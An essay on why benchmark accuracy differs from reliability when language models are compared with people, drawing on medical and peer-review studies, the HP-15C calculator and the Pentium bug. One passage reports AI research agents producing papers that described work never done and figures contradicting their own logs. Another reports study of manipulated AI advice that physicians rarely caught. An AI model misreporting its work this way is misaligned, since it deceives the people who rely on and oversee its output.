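# Accuracy and Reliability: What Comparisons of Language Models with Humans Can and Cannot Show

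## The claim that language models are more accurate than people, and what is inferred from it

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next, based on patterns learned from a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. These models also produce fluent, confident statements that are false, which researchers call hallucinations. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) attributes these errors to models guessing when they lack the answer.

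In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, said that "AI models probably hallucinate less than humans". Gülen's *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do* (2025) reports that he was answering a question from the news site TechCrunch at Anthropic's first developer conference, in San Francisco. The discussion was about whether such errors stand in the way of human-level AI, and Amodei thought they did not. His full sentence, quoted in Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025), adds that the answer depends on how one measures and that the models "hallucinate in more surprising ways". The second qualification is about the kind of errors models make, so a lower error count would not remove it.

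In *Anthropic CEO Claims AI Models Hallucinate Less Than Humans*, the TechCrunch reporter Zeff (2025) objected that Amodei's claim is hard to check because most hallucination tests compare models with one another, not with people. Zeff also contrasted Amodei's view with that of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had recently named factual errors as a serious limitation. He also cited a case involving Anthropic itself, in which Claude had made up citations in a legal document. The company's lawyers had to apologise, according to Business Today. Amodei conceded that the confident tone of false answers could be a problem.

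Zeff's objection still applied to newer tests. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, in which researchers put 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming to the leading models of early 2026, with two follow-up questions each. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases, and in about 60% without the search. We can use these rates to rank models, but not to judge whether a lawyer or a doctor would have done better with the same questions and the same time to answer.

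### Where models stand against experts in late 2026

Researchers have since scored people and models on the same material in many other tasks, and the frontier models (the most capable of their day) often win. In October 2026 *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that coordinates several language-model agents like a panel of consulting doctors. On 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83.2% of the time and the physicians 36.1%. On 325 emergency-department cases the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026). Little of the lead on the journal cases depends on the panel arrangement, since GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, scored 78.9% by itself, as the Hungarian news site Qubit reports in *Sokkal pontosabban diagnosztizál bonyolult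 eseteket a Microsoft AI-rendszere, mint a háziorvosok* (2026). In an earlier *Science* study, from April 2026, an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included actual cases from a Boston emergency department, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

Similar claims have been made about peer review. The political scientist Gary King and his Harvard colleague Steven Worthington took 134 reviews of 124 draft papers, all written by paid academic reviewers, and had Claude Opus write a matching review for each. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, conclude that the AI reviews were better by every measure they could construct. The evidence is weaker than that sounds. A second model, GPT-5.5, rated the AI review higher in every pair,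 but the three former journal editors who served as human judges read only ten pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. If each editor judged all ten, that comes to 26 judgements out of 30. The political scientist Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, calls the paper provocative but overclaimed. King and Worthington also cite two recent comparisons with conflicting results. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles at a medical journal. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria.

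Models also do clearly worse than people on some tests. *EuroExec* (2026), published in August, put 413 questions about executive decisions in European business to six frontier models. The best model solved about half under a generous definition of "solved", while human experts solved over 90%. In October, *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven AI systems 32 difficult patient cases each. The systems passed 47 of the 224 attempts (21%), and none passed more than a quarter of its cases. According to *ClinEdge*, a surgical trainee should be able to handle material at this level, but that expectation is weaker evidence than trainees' actual scores would be.

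The claim of higher accuracy is often true on the test behind it but false on others. People then draw practical conclusions from the tests where it is true. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, expects major medical deployments in 2027. King and Worthington call it realistic for some journals to stop routinely using human reviews. Reason's *AI is already beating human doctors in medical tests* (2026) argues more modestly that the systems could do more to assist doctors "if we let them". Each may turn out to be a good idea, but each involves relying on a system, and the tests measured only how often it was right.

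### Accuracy, capability and reliability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Accuracy is the share of those tasks that a system or a person answers correctly, usually measured in one run. Among other things, it doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from an honest "I don't know". Many benchmarks give zero for both, which rewards guessing, as IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* explains.

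Using a single run matters because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word (or piece of a word), and the software normally picks one at random, with likelier candidates picked more often. If the model gives "Tuesday" 60% and "Thursday" 40%, a user will probably see both over ten runs, even though the model hasn't changed. A different word early on can also change the rest of the answer. A score from one run therefore reflects only one set of random choices. In a second run, some right answers could become wrong and some wrong ones right, with little change in the total.

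Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, under conditions that suit it. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* reported a test in which AI agents had up to twelve hours to improve working scientific programs before final scoring on hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 of the 100 tasks. This is strong evidence of capability, but it is much less informative for a laboratory that plans to give the model ten minutes on a program that does not yet work.

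Reliability means dependable performance. A reliable person or system does a task correctly when it is repeated, reworded or set under ordinary working conditions, and any failures are predictable and do limited harm. High accuracy is usually part of this, but a system can be accurate without meeting the other conditions. In psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits, reliability is a property of a test, and a reliable test gives about the same scores when the same people take it again. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy every morning is reliable in the psychometric sense but not in the first sense, because its readings are wrong.

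### The inference and its five premises

Someone might reason that because a model scored higher than the doctors, patients can rely on it at least as much as on a doctor. This reasoning needs five further premises.

1. The tasks tested represent the target tasks, meaning the tasks, in their real proportions, on which someone intends to rely on the answerer. MAI-DxO worked through prepared case files. When it asked a question, another AI agent looked up the answer in existing records, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or misunderstand what the doctor wants to know. Microsoft and the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston are now running a trial that comes closer to practice. According to Qubit, the patients receive their usual care, those who consent also talk to the AI, and the researchers then compare its suggestions with the doctors' decisions.

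2. The people tested, and the conditions they worked under, represent the real alternative. The physicians whom MAI-DxO outscored were generalists, and the study did not include the specialists and teams who normally handle such complicated cases. Conditions can matter as much as qualifications. In a preprint from late 2026, fifteen models searched medical papers for errors that researchers had planted there, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of them. The human figure for comparison was 27%. It came from a 2008 study of 607 reviewers, and nobody had asked those reviewers to list every error, so many may have stopped at the first one bad enough to sink the paper, as the Polish site GeekWeek notes in *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* A gap of 69 points is unlikely to vanish under fairer conditions, but the two studies cannot show how much of it would remain.

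3. Users can tell doubtful answers from sound ones equally well on both sides. A colleague may hesitate, or say that a question lies outside her field, and the listener adjusts. A model's prose can be just as smooth when it is wrong. In a 2026 preprint that Hudes describes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, researchers gave 225 physicians written cases from neurological intensive care with AI advice attached. Where the researchers had steered the advice towards a harmful choice, the physicians chose harmfully in 49.4% of the decisions concerned, against 2.0% with sound advice, and only two of the 225 noticed the manipulation. Deliberate sabotage is not the same as an ordinary mistake, so these figures give no rate for everyday use. Nor do they settle the comparison. That would take the same experiment with bad advice from a human consultant, and physicians might catch that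 just as rarely.

4. The errors are alike in cost, detectability and correlation. *Edustories* (2026) offers a small, clean case of equal scores with unlike errors. Education experts and language models read real classroom case studies and predicted how each had turned out. The best model got 58.0% right, level with the weaker experts at 57.3% to 58.7%. The experts' mistakes consisted mostly of taking failures for short-term successes, while the model mainly confused short-term with long-term success. Which of the two is worse depends on the use: a school that wants to find its failing cases early might well prefer the model's mistakes. Detectability concerns whether an error comes to light before it does harm. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University set nine frontier systems to work on fifteen open research problems, and about 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed a check of scientific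 integrity, in most cases because they described work that the system had never done, according to Inc. Russia. Some papers gave figures that contradicted the system's own logs, which a reader with only the paper in hand could not have seen. (The judge was itself a model, GPT-6 Astra, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.) Errors are correlated when several answerers tend to make them on the same items. Forty doctors have forty sets of blind spots, at least in part, whereas forty copies of one model have largely the same set, and asking a second copy for a second opinion may add little.

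5. The average predicts each further use. A benchmark score averages over many different questions. A user has one question, or the same question again next week in other words, or a long job in which every step rests on the one before. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a study by OpenAI, opens with a request for the birthday of one Adam Tauman Kalai, with the instruction to answer only if the model knows it. A leading open model answered wrongly on all three attempts. For a user with that question, the model's average over thousands of other questions was no guide.

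If all five premises hold, a higher score is a good reason to rely on the model at least as much as on a person. The premises can also fail in ways that favour the model. The physicians in the MAI-DxO study could consult textbooks and online sources, which a doctor on a night shift may have no time to do, so their score could overstate how well doctors do in ordinary practice. King makes a similar point about peer review, where reviewers, authors and editors are all trying not to offend one another, a pressure that an AI reviewer doesn't face. If a premise fails, the score is no longer enough to determine whether to rely on the model as much as on a person, and the answer could be yes or no.

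The difference between accuracy and reliability is clearest when accuracy is equal. Suppose a company has 1,000 invoices to process and can give them to either A or B, each of which would get 950 right, an accuracy of 95%. A misreads all 50 handwritten invoices in the batch and makes no other mistakes. B's 50 mistakes can fall on any invoice, and B gives no sign of which ones are wrong.

Only A allows the company to divide the work safely, by sending the handwritten invoices to a clerk and letting the other 950 through unchecked. B's errors are not confined to a group of invoices that the company can pick out. If the clerk checks 50 invoices at random, she will catch 2.5 errors on average (5% of 50), and about 5% of the remaining 950 will still be wrong. To catch nine errors in ten, she would have to check 900 invoices, so the company could just as well give her the whole job.

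Suppose the company then takes on new customers who write by hand, so that 400 of every 1,000 invoices are handwritten. A's accuracy drops to 60%, while B's stays at 95%. B scores much higher on a benchmark with this mix, but A can still process 600 invoices that nobody needs to check, whereas all of B's need checking. Real people and machines fall somewhere between A and B, and B would become much more useful if it could flag even half of its errors in advance. A has its advantage only if the company knows that handwriting causes the errors and can spot handwritten invoices before relying on the results. Until the company learns the cause, A's errors seem as unpredictable as B's.

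## The calculator: how a machine came to be relied on within limits

People rely on pocket calculators without hesitation, so the calculator is an obvious model for relying on other machines that outscore people. Accuracy is only part of the reason people trust calculators.

Until well into the twentieth century, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Many worked on printed tables of logarithms, interest or the positions of the moon, which saved other people from repeating the same sums. Surveyors, builders and insurers had their own tables, and navigators needed them to work out where their ships were, as Dionysius Lardner explained in *The calculating engine*, an 1834 article about the mathematician Charles Babbage's machines.

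In 1821 Babbage and his friend John Herschel were checking astronomical tables that two human computers had calculated separately. The results disagreed so often that Babbage exclaimed, "I wish to god these calculations had been executed by steam", as Swade recounts in *Automatic Computation*. Babbage immediately began designing a calculating machine. Lardner later counted more than 3,700 errors that publishers had acknowledged in 40 volumes of tables, or over 90 per volume.

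Swade warns against taking Lardner's count at face value. Lardner had written up a lecture tour in which the scandal of faulty tables pleased audiences, and he ignored the corrections that tables had accumulated over decades of use. Experts in England, Sweden and France rejected the idea that table-making needed Babbage's machines. They had a point, because the errors in a printed table stay in the same place and can be listed, unlike the errors a human computer has yet to make. Once somebody finds a wrong entry, the publisher can announce it and every owner can correct it in ink, so an old table that many people have used may deserve more trust than a new one.

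### Errors with known limits

A calculator's errors are also consistent. Pressing the same keys gives the same result, right or wrong, so whatever a test shows today will still be true tomorrow. The manufacturer can therefore study the errors and tell users what to expect.

Hewlett-Packard's *HP-15C Advanced Functions Handbook* (1982), written for owners of the scientific pocket calculator, has an appendix of more than thirty pages on the calculator's accuracy. The HP-15C can handle magnitudes from 10⁻⁹⁹ to just under 10¹⁰⁰, but it keeps only ten significant digits, so it stores one third as 0.3333333333, which is slightly too small. Most results need similar rounding, and the appendix sorts the calculator's functions by how hard the resulting errors are to estimate.

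| Level | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, where whole numbers below ten billion should give whole numbers below ten billion | 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 |
| ∞ | The true result is outside the calculator's range. If it is too small, the display shows 0. If it is too large, the display shows the largest possible number and blinks. | A result below 10⁻⁹⁹ |
| 1 | At most half a unit in the tenth digit for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. Slightly more for other functions, and up to three units for some extremely large or small results. | 3²⁰¹, where the tenth digit comes out as 4 instead of 6 |
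| 1C | As in level 1 for a complex number as a whole, though its real or imaginary part alone may be less accurate | Products of complex numbers |
| 2 | The result is accurate for an input very slightly different from the one entered | Sines of angles in radians |

Level 2 allows errors that look alarming. The calculator's π key gives 3.141592654. If a user multiplies this by 10¹⁴ and takes the sine, the HP-15C shows about 0.799, but the true value is about −0.784. The angle amounts to about fifty trillion full turns, and the calculator uses a 13-digit value of π to find where the last one ends. Over so many turns, the tiny error in π adds up to more than three turns. The result is the correct sine of a slightly different angle, which agrees with the entered angle to about 13 digits. An engineer who measured the angle would never know it that precisely, so the calculator adds very little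 to the existing uncertainty.

Hewlett-Packard describes these levels as design goals, not guarantees. Its designers believed they could prove that they had met the goals, and extensive testing had given them no reason to doubt it. Such a proof matters because nobody can test every ten-digit number. For addition, a designer can show that the error stays below half a unit for all pairs of numbers within range.

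### A "broken" calculator and a consultant's pennies

Small errors at each step can produce a large error at the end. The appendix begins with an example called "A Broken Calculator", in which the user enters 10, presses the square root key fifty times and then squares the result fifty times. Each squaring should undo one square root, so the answer should be 10, but the HP-15C shows 1.

The first square roots are 3.162277660, 1.778279410 and 1.333521432. Each root brings the number closer to 1, and once it is close, each root roughly halves the remaining distance. By the thirty-third root the true value is about 1.00000000027. With ten digits the calculator can store 1.000000000 or 1.000000001 but nothing in between, so it stores exactly 1. All the remaining roots are then 1, and so are all fifty squares. The calculator would have stored the same 1 at this stage if the user had started with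 2 or 5,000, so even accurate squaring cannot recover the starting number.

If the user starts with a number between 0 and 1, the display ends up at 0. The roots now approach 1 from below, and the closest the calculator can get is 0.9999999999. The square root of that number is just under 0.99999999995, which rounds back to 0.9999999999, so taking more roots doesn't change it. Fifty squarings then produce a number with tens of thousands of zeros after the decimal point. That is far below 10⁻⁹⁹, so the calculator replaces it with 0.

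Every step was as accurate as ten digits allow. According to Hewlett-Packard, the example refutes the common beliefs that rounding errors do serious damage only when vast numbers of them accumulate, and that a few can do so only when someone subtracts nearly equal numbers. One rounding error just before the squaring starts would be enough to ruin the result, and the calculation contains no subtraction. The failure is still predictable, because anyone who knows that the calculator keeps ten digits can work out, with some mathematics, that every starting number from 1 upwards will give 1 and every positive number below 1 will give 0.

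Few people need to take fifty square roots, but the same thing can happen with money. In another example from the appendix, a company pays a consultant called Susan one penny per second for a year, into an account with 11.25% annual interest, compounded every second. Susan's HP-15C gives a total of $376,877.67, but the bank's total of $333,783.35 is correct. The interest for one second is 0.000000003567 of the balance. When Susan adds 1 to this figure, the calculator has room for only one of its digits and rounds the result to 1.000000004. This raises the annual rate used for compounding from 11.25% to about 12.6%.

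The appendix gives a short program that avoids the problem by rearranging the calculation. According to the appendix, the program would fail on some other calculators and large computers of the time, whose arithmetic was less accurate near 1. Users therefore needed to know about their particular machine rather than simply trust calculators in general.

Until the late 1950s, according to Hewlett-Packard, most experts expected rounding errors to ruin large computations. One famous scientist had concluded that computers would almost certainly fail to invert matrices (tables of numbers that represent systems of equations) as large as 40 by 40. By the mid-1960s, computers were routinely inverting 100 by 100 matrices. The scientist's mathematics was correct, but it applied to one way of setting up the problem, and mathematicians had since found better ones. They had also developed backward error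 analysis, the approach behind level 2, which means checking whether a computed result is the right answer to a slightly different question. Experience made people more willing to rely on computers, but they learned which calculations to rely on from the theory, which helped them tell the formulas that magnify rounding errors from those that don't.

### The Pentium bug

In 1994 Intel's Pentium, a widely sold computer chip, turned out to make arithmetic errors that rounding couldn't explain. The chip divides numbers much as people do in long division: it looks at the leading digits, guesses the next part of the answer, multiplies, subtracts and continues with the remainder. The guesses come from a table built into the chip, and some entries were missing. Where the table should have supplied a 2, the chip used 0, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Does Your PC Have the Pentium Bug?* Intel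 blamed a faulty script for leaving out five entries. Ken Shirriff later examined the circuits for *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) and found that a mathematical mistake had left out 16, although only five of them cause errors.

Anyone with a spreadsheet could see the Pentium's division bug by dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and multiplying the result by 3,145,727. This should give the original number, but a faulty Pentium gave 4,195,579. This was one of the worst cases. Most errors affected later digits, as Gwennap explained in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* in December 1994. He was most worried that the chip gave no sign when a result was wrong. A typical Windows program of the time probably failed every few days, but users noticed because it crashed.

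Intel and IBM, which sold computers with Pentium chips, published very different estimates of how often a user would meet the bug. Intel estimated once in 27,000 years, and Sharangpani and Barton (1994) presented the company's analysis in *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor*. IBM (1994) replied that a spreadsheet user could meet an error every 24 days. IBM's paper states the assumptions on both sides, so readers can redo the sums.

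| | Intel | IBM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a division goes wrong | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million | 90 times as high |
| Divisions per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million | 4,200 times as many |
| Average time between errors | 9 million days | 24 days | errors about 380,000 times as frequent |

Nine million days is about 24,600 years. The well-known figure of 27,000 years would follow from a rate of one in ten billion, so someone may have rounded the rate before converting it to years. The discrepancy is trivial compared with the gap between the two companies' estimates.

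The error rates differ because the companies made different assumptions about which numbers would be divided. Intel treated every possible pattern of binary digits as equally likely. But the bug affects divisors just below certain whole numbers, such as 3, 9 and 15, and ordinary arithmetic produces such divisors quite often. If a computer subtracts 1.1 from 4.1, the screen shows 3, but the stored result is slightly less than 3, because the computer cannot represent either decimal exactly in binary. IBM's researchers added and subtracted random sums of money, ten at a time. With amounts such as $3.47, 188 of 100,000 results were divisors that could trigger the bug, and with amounts such as $29.56, 45 were. Random binary patterns would produce such a divisor only once in about 13 billion. IBM settled on a rate of one risky divisor in 1,000 and estimated that one in 100,000 numerators would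 then cause an error, which gives one error in 100 million divisions.

IBM's number of divisions is harder to defend. IBM assumed that a user's spreadsheet recalculates for 15 minutes a day at full speed, about 4,700 divisions per second. Gwennap objected that a spreadsheet normally recalculates in a fraction of a second and mostly repeats earlier divisions, which will come out right again if they did the first time. He also pointed out that IBM sold chips that competed with Intel's. He accepted that ordinary arithmetic could produce risky divisors, but thought that IBM had neglected how often people divide by plain whole numbers, which are harmless. He regarded IBM's estimate of the error rate as an extreme upper limit.

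With IBM's error rate but Intel's 1,000 divisions a day, a user would wait about 270 years for an error, so an ordinary office worker was unlikely to encounter the bug even if IBM was right about the kinds of numbers involved. The wait would be about six years with Intel's error rate and IBM's 4.2 million divisions a day. But by Gwennap's estimate, some engineers' programs did up to 100 million divisions a day, enough for an error every three months even at Intel's rate.

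Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, independently found that the Pentium's error rate ranged from one in 40 billion for random numbers to one in a few thousand for especially vulnerable programs. The Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* reports that a program spending 1% of its time on division would make an error every 25 days at the lower rate and every second at the higher one. A single error rate for the chip therefore meant little without a description of the work it was doing. Edelman (1997), who studied the mathematics of the bug, thought it might be infeasible to evaluate the risk to users as a whole. Benchmarks have the same problem whenever their mix of tasks differs from the user's.

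Once engineers understood the bug, they could work around it. A program could check each divisor and, if it was risky, multiply both numbers by 7/8 before dividing. This moves the divisor out of the risky range without changing the answer. Gwennap put the loss of speed at under 5%. The Pentium resembled A in the invoice example, whose errors were manageable only once somebody knew their cause.

The public was less forgiving than one might expect given how unlikely errors were. At first Intel replaced chips only for customers who could explain why they needed high accuracy, and mathematics professors seemed to have an easier time getting a replacement, according to *The Pentium Problem*. After weeks of ridicule, the company offered everyone a free replacement. Gwennap had expected the replacement programme to cost less than $10 million, but it cost $475 million. Slater, writing in the same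 trade journal as Gwennap, found the bug understandable, since every microprocessor has bugs, and blamed Intel's executives for how they dealt with it. Intel had known about the problem for months before its customers did, which gave them reason to doubt its statements about errors, and such statements are useful only if users can believe them.

### A calculator that lies

If calculators are dependable, users may stop checking the answers. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, tested this with an on-screen calculator programmed to give wrong results on certain problems. They counted a student as suspicious of the result if the student re-entered the calculation or overrode the calculator with the correct answer.

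In the first study, half of the 240 undergraduates had the rigged calculator, which added 15% to the correct result on two of six problems. For 1,994 minus 1,942, it gave 60 instead of 52, and 20 of the 94 students who used it for this problem (21%) became suspicious. For 6,766 divided by 12, it gave 648 instead of about 564, and 8 of the 109 who used it (7%) became suspicious. At the end, 4 of the 120 students in this group reported that something had seemed wrong.

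In a second study, with 120 students at another university, the researchers made the errors much larger. The calculator now added 120%, so its answer to one version of the subtraction problem made a grandmother born in the 1940s well over 100 years old in 1994. The researchers also added two problems for which the calculator's answers broke basic rules of arithmetic: a negative result for −9 times −7, and 3.45 for 0.5 times 0.9. The third study repeated the second with 122 students and a chance to win a gift card for good performance.

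| Problem | Wrong result shown | Suspicious, study 2 | Suspicious, study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction of two years | 120% too high | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 120% too high | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | Wrong sign | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

Many of the students missed even blatant errors. Those with better number skills noticed more errors in all three studies, and in the second and third, students also noticed more when a problem was put in everyday terms, such as somebody's age. The prize seems to have made students try harder, since they scored higher on a separate test of number skills than students in the earlier studies, but it did not make them more suspicious.

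The students had reason to trust the calculator, since a working one practically never gets 1,994 minus 1,942 wrong, and checking every such result would remove most of the benefit of using it. The percentages also leave out students who did the sum without the calculator, and the researchers tested only four rigged problems. The more practical worry is mistakes that a working calculator cannot prevent, such as a mistyped number or the wrong operation. These also produce implausible results, and LaCour and colleagues designed the rigged calculator to imitate them.

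The same studies also asked students to simplify −5.25², this time without rigging the calculator. By convention, the square is applied before the minus sign, so the answer is negative. Only 7 of 120 students got this right in the second study and 9 of 122 in the third. Most students multiplied 5.25 by 5.25 on the calculator, got the correct product and gave a positive answer. Research on nursing students suggests a similar pattern, though the results are mixed. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students*, a literature review, describes one study in which students with calculators made fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones. In another, calculators helped slightly overall but not with conceptual problems, and a third found no significant difference.

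### "A calculator for words"

In *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”* (2023), the programmer Willison compared language models to calculators. He wanted to discourage people from using a model like a search engine, because it cannot retain every fact in its training text and may invent what is missing. He recommended using it for the operations it is good at, such as summarising, rewriting or extracting facts from text that the user supplies.

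Willison soon acknowledged a flaw in the comparison, which the writer Andy Baio had pointed out to him. Unlike a calculator, a language model can give different answers to the same input. Developers can largely remove this difference by making the software pick the most likely word every time instead of choosing at random. The model will then usually give the same answer when a user repeats a question exactly, but that answer does not guarantee how it will respond to a reworded or slightly different question.

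Calculators also behave consistently across related inputs. On the HP-15C, the sine of −x is always exactly the negative of the sine of x. For most functions, if a larger input should give a larger result, the calculator will never show a smaller one. Testing some inputs therefore gives some information about nearby ones. For language models, it isn't clear which inputs count as nearby. We can state how far 2.000 is from 2.001, but there is no accepted way to measure the distance between two questions about a tenancy agreement. Changing one word in a question may leave the right answer unchanged or reverse it.

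Willison also quotes a reply by Anthony Bucci, who argues that a calculator has well-defined uses and well-understood behaviour, whereas a chatbot's uses are open-ended. This seems the more serious objection. A user cannot ask the HP-15C for legal advice, and it shows an error message or blinks when some calculations fail or go out of range. A chatbot accepts requests for a summary of a contract and for the birthday of the contract's author in the same box, and may answer both with equal fluency. Willison advises staying with certain uses, but the user has to remember which ones. Even within those uses, Willison had caught the Bing and Bard chatbots of 2023 adding invented details to text that should have come entirely from their search results.

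Eldin Milak, who lectures at Curtin University in Australia, has criticised the comparison of chatbots with calculators from a linguistic perspective, in an article that ScienceAlert republished. He agrees with critics that it can hide the troubling sides of chatbots, because calculators have no built-in biases, raise no fundamental ethical dilemmas and "don't make mistakes". But he defends the idea that language models calculate. English speakers say "strong tea" and not "powerful tea" because they have heard the first far more often, and language models calculate such patterns on an enormous scale. He thinks the mistake is to suppose that a system that calculates how people talk about love or knowledge must itself have love or knowledge.

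Milak's claim that calculators don't make mistakes is overstated. Susan's HP-15C was off by $43,094.32, and the Pentium got some divisions wrong that a schoolchild could do by hand. These errors help the comparison in one respect, because mistakes alone don't disqualify a machine. People came to rely on computer arithmetic while it still had faults, and they learned from experience which calculations needed care. Users of language models can learn in the same way, and many have.

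The limits of a language model are harder to learn than those of a calculator. An HP-15C from 1982 does arithmetic the same way today, so everything its owner has learned about it still applies. Companies replace their language models every few months, and a user who has learned where one model fails must partly start again with the next. There is also no theory of a model's errors comparable to the one in Hewlett-Packard's appendix. A developer can report that a model answered 95% of test questions correctly but cannot use the model's design to calculate a limit on how wrong the next answer will be.

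### When a language model does arithmetic

Arithmetic is the one task where the calculator and the language model are direct alternatives. A language model that multiplies without help writes the product the way it writes a sentence, one piece at a time. For 48,367 times 91,254, a rough estimate shows that the answer is about 4.4 billion, and the last digit must be 8 because 7 times 4 is 28. The middle digits are much harder, since they depend on many smaller products and on what carries over between columns. The correct answer is 4,413,682,218, but 4,413,782,218 would look just as convincing, and it is wrong by 100,000. A model can improve its chances by writing out the smaller products first, as people do on paper, but each of them is also generated text and may contain an error.

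Many chatbots can instead pass the calculation to an ordinary program. The model writes a line of code such as "48367 * 91254", the program calculates the product, and the software adds the result to the text from which the model continues. Willison described the same arrangement for web searches in 2023. The multiplication itself is then as reliable as the program that does it, with the same repeatability and known limits. Scores for a model with and without such a tool therefore describe two different systems, and users need to know which one they are using. If the model controls when the tool is used, they may get different systems at different times.

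The tool cannot detect when it has been given the wrong calculation. Suppose a patient weighs 132 pounds and should receive 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight. If the model fails to convert pounds to kilograms and sends "5 * 132" to the program, the program will correctly return 660, but the correct dose is about 300 milligrams. A nurse with a pocket calculator can make the same mistake, and neither the calculator nor the program will give a warning.

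## Which tasks are compared

An overall score depends on how well an answerer does on each kind of task and on how common each kind is. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of the different kinds, adding up to 1, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the answerer's accuracies on them, then

expected accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Benchmark designers set the mix of routine and unusual cases when they choose the questions. In use, the mix depends on which patients come to the clinic or which letters arrive at the office. Suppose a model gets 98% of routine cases right and 60% of unusual ones, while a person gets 93% and 85%. The model is then more accurate overall only if more than five in six cases are routine.

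| Share of unusual cases | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.2% | 92.2% |
| One in six | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| 40% | 82.8% | 89.8% |

The model is 5 points better on routine cases and 25 points worse on unusual ones, so it scores higher overall only if fewer than one case in six is unusual. A benchmark with 10% unusual cases would correctly show the model ahead on its own questions, but a specialist clinic that gets other doctors' puzzling cases would be wrong to rely on that result. Similarly, Intel and IBM disagreed about the Pentium partly because they assumed different mixes of divisions.

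Scores for each kind of task are much more useful than a total. If the model were better on both kinds, it would have the higher total whatever the share of each. If the model and the person are each better on one kind, as here, they can divide the work like A and the clerk in the invoice example. Together they would get 96.7% right, more than either alone, if 10% of cases were unusual and every case was sorted correctly.

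The weights matter in at least one real comparison. Guo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, gave three models and two doctors 125 questions from the Chinese qualifying examination for prenatal ultrasound screening. The more senior doctor got 112 right (89.6%), and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 107 (85.6%). The doctor's lead came from the 20 questions that each described a patient, of which the doctor got 19 right and Claude 12. On the other 105 questions, Claude was slightly ahead, 95 to 93. With the same accuracy on each type of question, Claude would have come first overall if patient descriptions had made up less than about 5% of the examination instead of 16%. One doctor and 20 questions are weak evidence, and the differences in total scores were not statistically significant.

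### How the choice of questions favours one side

Test designers want to mark answers quickly and consistently, so they tend to choose questions that have one clear answer, include all the necessary information and require a single step. These choices usually favour models. For example, before a case report appears in a journal, a doctor has decided what to ask the patient, ordered the tests and left out whatever turned out to be irrelevant. A model that reads the report benefits from this work. In practice, mistakes can happen at each of these stages, but the test covers only the diagnosis made from the finished report.

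Some studies have tested models with incomplete information. Peter Attia, a physician who writes about medical research, points out that in the April 2026 *Science* study of an OpenAI model, which included emergency patients in Boston, the model's advantage was greatest at early triage, when the least information was available. Guo and colleagues' examination also included linked questions in which information about a patient arrived step by step, and Grok-4 slightly outscored the senior doctor on them (95.7% to 93.6%). But the models in both studies worked from information that somebody else had written down, so these results don't show how well the models would gather more information themselves.

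Other choices put models at a disadvantage. Designers who want a difficult benchmark often keep only the questions that a current model got wrong. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the designer keeps the other 100. If the model gives the same answers again, it will score 0% on the new test. A person who would have got 800 of the original questions right might get half of the remaining 100 right and look far more accurate than the model. The filter lowers newer models' scores less, because they don't fail on exactly the same questions.

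SimpleQA is OpenAI's collection of short factual questions. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that each question needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, and had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate. A SimpleQA score therefore likely understates how well models answer simple factual questions in general, and it gives little evidence of how well they handle questions without a clear answer.

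### Twenty-one models and 29 patients

The scoring rule can change a task as much as the choice of questions does. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 written patient cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case begins with a patient's symptoms and findings and asks for a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain them. It then asks about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment.

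The results, published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, seemed to differ sharply between tasks. HealthDay (2026) reported that all the models had failure rates above 80% on differential diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, announced that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time.

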